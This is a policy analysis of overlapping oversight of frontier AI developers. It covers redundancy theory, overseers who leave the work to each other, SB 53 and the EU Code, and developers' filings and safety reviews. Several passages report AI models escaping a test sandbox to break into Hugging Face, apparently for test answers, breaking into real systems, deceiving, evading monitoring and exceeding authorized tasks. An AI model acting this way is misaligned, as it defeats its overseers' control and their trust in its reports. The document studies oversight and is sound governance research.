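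Another of Warren's figures suggests that the reusable share can be much lower than the 80 percent in the first example. Banks said they could reuse only 30 percent of their examination documents, because regulators' examinations differ slightly in scope and timing. At that rate, the five illustrative filings would take 456 hours instead of 216. Bank examiners currently ask many more questions than the state officials who receive AI developers' reports. If those officials become more active, developers may be able to reuse less of their documents, even if the laws stay the same.

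The Bank Policy Institute wanted fewer and better-coordinated examinations, so it had a reason to emphasize the burden. Warren did not say how many firms "several" meant. Estimates can also depend heavily on who makes them, as a separate dispute shows. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* reports that banks estimated 21.41 hours for each suspicious activity report, a notice of possible financial crime, while the government estimated 1.98 hours.

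The two sides may differ tenfold because they counted different work. If a bank includes time spent investigating customers, some of its 21 hours go to catching criminals, which is the purpose of the rule. AI developers could likewise count months of safety testing as time spent on a model report.

Besides surveying state governments, GAO compared the federal rules directly. It found that between 49 and 79 percent of specific security settings, such as the number of log-on attempts a system allows, conflicted among the four agencies it examined. A state could often satisfy every agency by adopting the tightest limit, so many of these settings would not strictly conflict. GAO accepted that an agency's mission could justify some of the variation. Still, StateScoop reported that 34 of the 50 security chiefs saw moderate to very great variation in the requirements, and that a majority found that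 the differences distracted them from protecting their networks.

There is less evidence about incentives. Several banks told the Bank Policy Institute that they had paused or delayed new security projects, including preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they resolved examiners' findings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this, since an examiner can see whether a bank has resolved a finding but cannot easily measure how ready the bank is for a future threat.

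A shortage of time could explain the delays just as well. Other banks kept similar projects on schedule, but their staff worked exceptionally long hours, which in many cases led to burnout and resignations. Those banks seem to have been willing to do both jobs but had too few people.

Hiring may not free managers from compliance work. The Bank Policy Institute's letter reports that banks employed 62 percent more compliance staff in 2023 than in 2016. Over the same period, the share of time that top managers spent on compliance rose by 75 percent, which implies an increase from about 24 percent to 42 percent. Perhaps regulators' demands grew faster than the new staff could handle, or perhaps managers could not delegate the work examiners cared about most. Senior staff were also the scarcest resource at the Dutch agencies.

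The letter also complains that regulators increasingly issue formal findings about small fixes and administrative procedures instead of systemic cyber risks. If this is true, examiners are rewarding what they can easily check, as the theory predicts. But banks would prefer fewer findings of any kind, and the letter doesn't say how many were about trivial matters.

Somewhat better evidence for the incentive comes from how companies pay their own people. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. They also compare fast-food franchise owners, who keep at least 90 percent of sales before costs, with managers of chain-owned restaurants, who typically get no bonus for sales or profit.

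Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the chain keeps its managers' incentives weak so that they don't neglect the restaurant's long-term value to raise this year's figures. This fits the theory, but the example concerns employees' pay, not a company's response to regulators. An AI regulator also cannot replace a developer's management the way a chain can replace a manager who neglects the restaurant.

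Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reported in September that representatives of three US infrastructure sectors had told GAO that conflicting and redundant cybersecurity rules made their jobs much harder. At an earlier GAO panel, industry representatives recommended measurable ways to judge whether cybersecurity mandates work, according to CU Times (2026). Such measures would do more to settle the argument over these rules than another survey of compliance hours.

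A direct test would compare how breaches changed at companies that gained another overseer with how they changed at similar companies that did not. Researchers could hardly do this for frontier AI, because there are few developers and the disasters that concern legislators are rare. They could more easily ask a developer which employees worked on each filing, how long it took, and whether it led to any change in the model or its safeguards.

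## Whether several overseers see more than one

Reporting to several overseers takes a developer's time and can shift its effort toward paperwork, so overlap is worth having only if it catches risks that a single overseer would miss. Overlap can do that well when overseers gather their own evidence and each takes the job seriously. But most overseers of frontier AI depend on developers' own reports, and few are responsible for combining them.

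### The case for overlap

Martin Landau made the classic argument for duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He argued that airliners are reliable because they are redundant, and described a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a faulty rudder because other features of the aircraft could compensate.

Administrative reformers usually wanted a government in which no two agencies did the same job. Landau answered them with a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, which Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes at length. A system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough spare parts and the parts fail independently. Each spare adds a fixed cost but divides the chance of total failure.

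If each of four independent overseers has a 0.4 chance of finding a serious flaw in a model, all four miss it with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, so at least one finds it with probability 0.87. A single overseer would have to more than double its chance of success to match that. Each additional overseer helps less, with the second adding 0.24 to the chance of detection and the fourth only 0.09.

Overlap can also expose an overseer's own mistakes. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US Department of Defense, which was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch and learned how high that price was only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Similarly, officials who accept a model report may never discover what they missed unless someone else examines the same model.

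Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, warned that an organization with no spare parts cannot tolerate error. Chrysler, for example, eliminated its parts inventory to save money, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. But they wanted redundancy mainly where a failure would be devastating, as with the three navigation systems on a Boeing 747. By that standard, several authorities should check whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, but one is enough to keep a list of its developer's owners.

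Scott's *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000) applied the idea to overseers themselves. Privately run prisons in Britain answered to courts, auditors, an inspectorate, an ombudsman and a controller, who was stationed in the prison and could impose penalties. A controller who worked beside the prison's director every day might come to sympathize with the director too much, but Scott expected that one of the other overseers would probably notice.

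Scott also welcomed disagreement among overseers. Prison inspectors care about humane treatment and auditors care about cost, and Scott thought the aim should "not be to iron out conflict, but to exploit it". If concern about cost began to crowd out humane treatment, the government could weaken the financial incentives or make it easier for prisoners to complain.

This seems to contradict Koppell, who thought conflicting expectations made organizations less effective. The two views are compatible if somebody can adjust the balance between overseers, as the British government could with its prisons, but nobody can do that for both EU and California regulators.

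More overseers also raise more false alarms. If each of four overseers independently objects to a safe model 5 percent of the time, at least one will object about 19 percent of the time. This does little harm if an objection leads to a few questions, but a lot if any overseer can stop a release.

### Four readers of one report

Redundancy fails when one fault disables every spare. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems, and experts thought losing all of them was practically impossible. In 1989 an engine on one DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris cut the lines of all three.

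Scott warned that several overseers can fail together when an organization hides the same facts from all of them. This can also happen without deliberate concealment, because a developer that never ran the right test has nothing to report.

Suppose four overseers read the same developer-written document, which reveals the flaw half the time, and each independently spots a revealed flaw with probability 0.8. One overseer then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, as before. At least one of the four succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.50. Adding more overseers cannot raise this above 0.50, because nobody can find a flaw that the document leaves out.

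The table compares this case with independent overseers, and with overseers who relax when they know that others are watching.

| Chance that at least one overseer finds the flaw | One overseer | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gathers its own evidence | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| All read the same document | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Each one's chance falls to 0.1 when others are watching | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

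A different kind of overseer helps more than another reader. If one of the four readers instead tests the model independently, with a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of the four finds it rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

The current arrangements look more like the second row than the first. The same company writes both the EU's model report and the states' transparency reports, largely from the same tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the rules of 19 countries and the EU, a group that excludes the United States and China and has no developer at the frontier. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, 90 relied on self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some allowing both.

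The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to an independent source of evidence, because it tests models itself. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. It recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month, so overseers could also have learned of the problem from the companies, but only if the companies looked for it and disclosed what they found.

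The EU's AI Office could become a second independent tester, since it can demand access to a model. It has been buying outside expertise in five areas of systemic risk, and METR has a contract to help with the Office's methods for assessing loss of control. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk. It is well qualified for both jobs, but if overseers and developers rely on the same few evaluators, they may share those evaluators' blind spots.

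### Why overseers may leave the work to each other

In the last row of the table, four overseers do worse than one. If each one's chance of finding the flaw falls from 0.4 to 0.1 because others are watching, together they find it with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. The drop has to be large, since four overseers still do better than one as long as each keeps a chance above 0.12.

Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) uses a mathematical model to explain why overseers might relax their oversight even when they all want the same thing. In the model, two legislative committees oversee an agency carrying out a project for them. Only the agency knows how hard the project is. Each committee can pay for an audit that may reveal this, and both committees learn what either audit finds.

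Suppose learning the truth about an agency is worth 10 to each of two committees, and a perfectly reliable audit costs 12. The audit would be worth 20 to them together, so one of them should buy it. But neither will pay 12 for something worth only 10 to itself, so nobody audits the agency.

Better auditing can make this worse. Suppose an audit costs 2.3 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If one committee is already auditing, a second audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 60 to 84 percent. That increase is worth 2.4 to the second committee, more than the audit costs, so both committees audit.

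Now suppose the success rate improves to 70 percent. A second audit would raise the chance of learning the truth from 0.70 to 0.91, which is worth only 2.1 to the committee that pays for it. So one committee drops out, and the chance falls from 0.84 to 0.70. The two committees are worse off overall, even after counting the money they save.

Gailmard stresses that such neglect is "by no means guaranteed". When audits are cheap enough, each committee buys as many as the two would have chosen together, and when they are very expensive, neither should buy any. A committee may also audit for its own reasons, such as favorable press coverage for exposing waste.

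Studies of real governments are broadly consistent with the model, though none measures relaxed effort directly. Clinton and colleagues (2014) found that when more congressional committees oversee an agency, Congress has less influence over its policy than the president does. *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* used data on nearly half a million villages to compare Indian officials who answered to one politician with officials who answered to several. A public employment program ran about 10 percent better where oversight was not divided. The difference shrank where politicians could claim credit for improvements, as Gailmard's reasoning about private benefits suggests.

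The political scientist Scott Sagan raised similar doubts about adding guards to protect nuclear sites. An extra guard might introduce a fault that disables the whole system, encourage the other guards to shirk, or make managers feel safe enough to take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

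In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn accepted that extra guards could cause problems and suggested others, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. But Bunn pointed out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

Gailmard thought the model could apply, with some changes, to agencies that regulate companies. Unlike the committees, the overseers of frontier AI do not automatically learn what the others find. Much of what developers file is confidential, so an official in Albany who relied on officials in Brussels to read a report carefully might never learn what they found.

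However, an overseer's investigation can benefit other jurisdictions even if the overseer does not share its findings. If the AI Office persuades a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, the developer will probably fix it for users in New York too. New York then benefits from an investigation it did not fund, which gives it an incentive to leave the next one to the AI Office.

The chance to claim credit might keep an overseer from relaxing because others are also watching. An elected attorney general who wins a fine can announce it to voters, so the new enforcement unit in New York may have more reason to investigate than an office that handles confidential filings. There is no direct evidence yet on whether any of these overseers has relaxed because of the others.

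### Choosing among overseers

Keohane warned that a shrewd organization might add overseers so that it could side with the friendliest. Gibson (2017) argues in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* that American intelligence agencies "forum shop" in this way, and that the agencies, rather than their overseers, end up dictating policy.

Meta refused to sign the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta is still subject to the AI Office's oversight, because the Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code.

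Meta gained freedom over the form of its account. It avoided the Code's fixed deadlines and list of required contents, and can argue for its own reading of the Act's general terms. It also gave up some certainty, since the AI Office may find its alternative inadequate. Meta chose how to answer an overseer, which is less serious than choosing its overseer.

Developers have more freedom with voluntary overseers. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. A developer could submit a model it expects to test well, publicize the result, and withhold a more worrying one. An official in another country might then take the British test as reassurance about the company as a whole. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code had little influence because major frontier developers had not signed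 it.

A developer can also give overseers different amounts of information about the same model. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules are easier to divide by country than data protection rules were. Companies that rebuilt their databases to comply with European privacy law had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere, but an AI developer can sell an identical model everywhere and send its full documentation only to Europe.

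Others reply that the safety measures in the EU Code apply to the model itself, so signatories will in practice follow them worldwide. Both points could be right. Safeguards built into a model would reach users in countries with no such requirements, but officials there would know less about whether the safeguards work.

The largest American developers have less room to choose than Keohane's warning suggests. They cannot avoid the state laws without giving up large parts of the American market, or the AI Office without leaving Europe. They do have choices about voluntary testing and about how much to disclose beyond the legal minimum.

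### The export-control order of June 2026

The Dutch agencies avoided multiple accountabilities disorder partly because the ministry won every conflict. A US government order made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, so the government may now have a similar position over frontier developers.

No state, and no authority in Brussels or London, could reverse the order, and the models stayed unavailable for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited another release at the government's request, which suggests that Washington can sometimes restrict releases without issuing an order.

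This is strong evidence that the federal government can stop an American developer from offering a model. None of the developer's other overseers has shown comparable power over a release.

The power to forbid a release is still narrower than the ministry's authority. The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, and Washington could not overrule it. When two authorities can each forbid a release, neither outranks the other, and the developer has to satisfy both. The order also did not change Anthropic's other obligations or settle which facts Anthropic had to give California and how detailed its reports to the AI Office should be.

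The Dutch managers could also predict whose view would prevail on which issues. A developer can be fairly sure that the federal government will win if it objects to a release, but is much less sure when it will object, especially while the administration refuses to disclose information about its testing framework.

An unpredictable superior may steady a company less than having no superior at all. If managers cannot tell what would provoke another order from Washington, they might devote a great deal of senior staff's attention to Washington and leave the rest for the other overseers. The company would then look more like it was ranking its overseers by power than swinging between them.

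The order could also encourage other overseers to relax. If state officials assume that federal testers will catch the most dangerous models, they have less reason to study the reports they receive. Yet federal officials may be looking mainly at national security, and a developer could ignore its own safety framework and still have its model pass their tests.

### Blame after a failure

Shared oversight gives every overseer someone else to blame, as when Dutch ministries let the boards take the criticism. If a frontier model helped an attacker shut down a hospital network and patients died, each overseer could blame another, even though the developer had filed every report on time.

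California's emergency officials could say that no law required them to review the developer's internal-use summaries. The Illinois auditor was hired to check whether the company followed its own procedures. The UK institute may have tested the model but had no power to block it, and the AI Office had a model report that described the risk as acceptable. The developer could say that none of them had objected.

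All of this could be true, and it would leave the public unable to say who should have prevented the deaths. Officials who expect to share the blame in this way also have less to lose by neglecting the work beforehand.

A single overseer could not pass the blame to another authority, but it would have more reason to hide its mistakes, and nobody would be well placed to expose them. When overseers quarrel after an accident, they may reveal documents and warnings that would otherwise have stayed private. The quarrel is most useful if the law had already made clear what each overseer was supposed to look for.

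### Who puts the reports together

Finding a flaw helps little if the overseer that finds it can neither act nor tell someone who can. Suppose the four independent overseers in the first calculation don't share their findings and only one can order a correction. The chance that at least one finds the flaw is still 0.87, but the chance of a correction order is only 0.40.

Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

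Some risks are also visible only to someone who compares reports from several companies. Suppose models from three developers learn the same trick for evading monitoring. Each developer decides that its case does not materially increase catastrophic risk, so none reports it. Together, the three cases would suggest a weakness in how the whole industry trains or monitors its models.

Schwab and colleagues looked for a body that would notice such a pattern and found none. They identified 27 provisions that require, recommend or prepare for the reporting of serious AI incidents. Each concerns one actor reporting on what it controls, such as a provider on its own model. No rule in the sample requires anyone to combine reports across providers, and no body is responsible for maintaining an overall view. One provision comes close by directing a supervisor to understand all the models its licensees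 use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports.

The study describes what rules require, not what officials do. AI Office staff receive model reports from several developers and could compare them without being specifically told to. The study also excludes the United States, and therefore the state laws. However, Schwab and colleagues cite research comparing California's law with the EU's, which found that neither links related incidents that are individually too small to report, and found no duty to report near misses.

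Overseers could fill some of these gaps by sharing information. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under a confidentiality arrangement. An international network links the government institutes that test AI, but comparing test methods is a much smaller step than sharing a company's confidential report.

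Gailmard's model gives overseers another reason to share findings. Two committees that don't know how difficult an agency's project is get less effort from the agency than a single committee would, because each designs its rewards without considering the effect on the other. This loss disappears when both know how difficult it is. The model suggests that by sharing, overseers could gain much of the benefit of a merger while keeping their separate powers. But overseers who know that the others will share are also more tempted to leave the work to them.

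Sharing information helps only if the overseers receiving it have people to read it. The AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside, and New York's enforcement unit was still hiring in November 2026. An overseer could read the reports of a few large developers, but judging them requires people who understand the newest models, and the developers are competing to hire them too.

California's yearly summary of incident reports will be one of the few accounts that combine reports from different developers. If it gives enough technical detail, officials elsewhere could learn that models at different companies had deceived their developers in the same way. If it only counts incidents, officials will know how many there were but not whether they had a common cause.

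## What developers' filings and conduct show so far

Frontier developers have done some serious safety work since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but little of it resulted from reporting duties. Most of it followed an incident, a company's own tests or an outside evaluator's work. Several developers have also weakened their promises, apparently more because of competition than because of too many overseers.

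### What would count as evidence

A company that changed nothing can publish a polished report, and one that rebuilt its safeguards can publish a dull one. To detect box-ticking, an outsider has to compare a developer's documents over time and against what the developer did. Four signs would suggest it:

- The developer copies its analysis of an old model into the report on a new one.
- Its commitments become vaguer once a government can enforce them.
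- It keeps a separate compliance document that plays no part in its decisions.
- It runs the same tests after a reporting duty begins as it did before.

If a developer ran a new test, delayed a release or changed a safeguard because of something it learned while preparing a report, that would be a sign that its reporting had substance.

Developers may reuse text because several overseers want the same facts. Reuse is worrying when a developer submits last year's risk assessment for a more capable model.

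The public record also leaves out some of the best and worst conduct. Much of what developers file is confidential, and a developer that abandons a dangerous model before release publishes no transparency report about that model.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic added a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

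Anthropic wrote that the new framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements," while the older policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic also lists both documents as relevant to its Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code. The company therefore has one framework for all its legal overseers and a voluntary policy of its own, instead of a separate framework for each government.

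| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with SB 53 and other laws | Voluntary policy |
| Risks covered | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | High-stakes sabotage; automated AI research; chemical and biological weapons |
| Internal models | No binding provisions, according to one critic | Regular risk reports cover those that could pose significantly more risk than public models |
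| Who can punish a breach | California's attorney general | Nobody directly |

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy because version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic may have written some of the compliance framework only because the law required it. That is less likely for the parts on cyber offense, because Anthropic tests its models extensively for that risk.

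Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made the more serious criticism that the compliance framework is a weaker alternative to the voluntary policy, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages risks from internal use. If Calvin is right, a developer can meet that requirement without promising anything specific, and California would struggle to fine it for breaking its promises.

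The voluntary policy became less demanding too. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language and turned protection against theft by the most capable governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, added a public list of nonbinding safety goals, and promised a risk report every three to six months explaining its decisions to proceed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by July 8, about one a month.

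Anthropic weakened the policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the idea that companies retreat from promises once a state can enforce them, but Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in a separate document. It explained the change by saying that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. It also argued that the old policy had discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's own policy created that incentive without any regulator, but a state that fines companies for breaking their frameworks could strengthen it.

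Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information as the summaries California requires and the model reports the EU Code requires. Anthropic can therefore reuse one analysis for several overseers. SB 53 lets it send summaries about its internal models to the state confidentially, but the company has published more about those models than the law requires.

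### How the frameworks compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes the most systematic comparison, a twice-yearly index of leading AI companies. Part of the index compares what the companies' published frameworks promise on the same topics. The institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), published before SB 53 took effect, reported that three of the companies had no public safety framework.

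The frameworks that did exist were hard to rank, because a commitment can be more specific without being more demanding. Anthropic described its thresholds mainly in words, while xAI gave numbers. One of xAI's limits was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test called MASK. An outsider could easily check that limit, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

The comparison also includes a case where a framework seems to have changed a company's conduct. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early alert for cyberattack capabilities without reaching the level Google considers critical. Google responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner. No state law on frontier AI was in force at the time.

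By mid-2026, the index covered nine companies and reported a general retreat. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

An index that scores published frameworks rewards careful writing but cannot show whether developers follow their frameworks. For example, Drew writes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published its safety policy in August 2025 and soon broke it by releasing a coding model.

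### The alleged breach of SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had broken SB 53. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released a model without the special safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires for models of that kind. The safeguards are meant to stop these models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Releasing the model without them would have broken the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

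OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model did not. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

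The dispute concerns both what the framework means and what the model can do. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

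California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February, and the allegation remains unproven. The case still shows how much discretion a developer has when it writes the rule, interprets it and runs the tests. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, so critics could challenge it.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low bar: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If OpenAI did fall short, multiple accountabilities are unlikely to be the reason, because the allegation involves one law and a framework that OpenAI also uses for its own release decisions.

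### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, is low. It bases this argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harm.

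METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their reasoning is not very reassuring, because capabilities are the part of the argument most likely to change with the next model.

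They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This last finding matters for the state laws, which rely on the public to read redacted documents. In this case, the public version would have reassured readers more than the full one.

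Anthropic's risk report seems to have been a sincere attempt to prove its conclusion, though it did not succeed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several failures that Anthropic disclosed in it, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A company that only wanted to meet a formal requirement probably would not have volunteered this.

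METR called its October review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication check.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers have a strong incentive to judge such questions in their own favor, as Anthropic had said of its old policy.

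Greater access came with more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not check much of its reasoning.

METR's earlier reviews led to changes in Anthropic's documents. In March, METR reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage risk and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. In May, METR expected similar changes to the February risk report. The reviews were more than a formality, though a change to a safeguard would be stronger evidence of this than a revised report.

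### Incidents, delays and outside assessors

The best evidence that scrutiny can reveal a risk comes from an accident at Anthropic. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

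In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might never have found the fourth incident without having to prepare its evidence for someone else.

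By the end of August, Anthropic had also changed its security and alignment practices in response to these break-ins and to an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Charnock and colleagues describe an earlier case where British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. In each case the developer had agreed to the testing or review.

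OpenAI had a more serious accident in July, when models it was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role a few days after Hugging Face reported the attack. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California.

In August, OpenAI reported that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

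That month OpenAI also asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The request suggests that OpenAI doesn't see regulation only as paperwork, but as Darren Kimura of the company AI Squared pointed out, the proposal could also burden smaller competitors.

A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

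A developer loses much more by delaying a release than by writing a report, so OpenAI's delay is strong evidence that its tests influence its decisions. It is weaker evidence that the reporting laws do, because OpenAI attributed the decision to its own standards and also had commercial reasons to hold back a model that customers could not trust.

The laws may still have contributed. If OpenAI's framework promised that its models would meet those standards, SB 53 gave it a legal reason to keep the promise. The EU Code also requires signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before proceeding, and in August the AI Office had gained the power to impose fines.

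Both companies then gave outside assessors more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

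No law in force required this much access. The EU Code encourages outside evaluation, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the companies may partly have been preparing for future demands. But they had cooperated with outsiders before most of these laws applied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

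| What the developer did | Apparent reason | Did a law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic published a compliance framework | SB 53 | Yes |
| Anthropic found a fourth break-in | Preparing transcripts for METR | No |
| OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack | The attack had become public | Not SB 53; possibly the EU Code, in a confidential report |
| OpenAI paused some work on Astra | The model reached a cyber threshold | Only if its framework promised this |
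| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Not directly |
| Both companies admitted outside assessors | Voluntary agreements | No |

Only the first action in the table, publishing a document, was clearly required by law. The actions most likely to have reduced risk appear to have had other causes. This comparison probably understates the laws' effect somewhat, because companies have little reason to announce that a legal duty forced them to improve.

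### Why the number of overseers is hard to blame

Thin reports and weaker promises could have several causes, and the record fits some better than others.

Competition is the explanation with the most direct support, since Anthropic gave it as the reason for weakening its policy. It could also explain why four rival companies retreated from similar promises at around the same time. Competition would have the same effect on a developer with only one overseer.

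The rules could also produce thin reports. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally. A short summary with little evidence may therefore fully meet California's requirements. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the main choices the state still has to make.

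Weak enforcement is a third possibility. A developer that expects nobody to question its report has little reason to improve it. This is hard to assess while California does not disclose its investigations.

The number of overseers explains the known cases less well. xAI broke its policy before any state law on frontier AI was in force, and OpenAI's alleged breach involved only one such law. But state laws do not overlap until January 2027, so any harm from the overlap might not have had time to appear.

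### A study that could separate the causes

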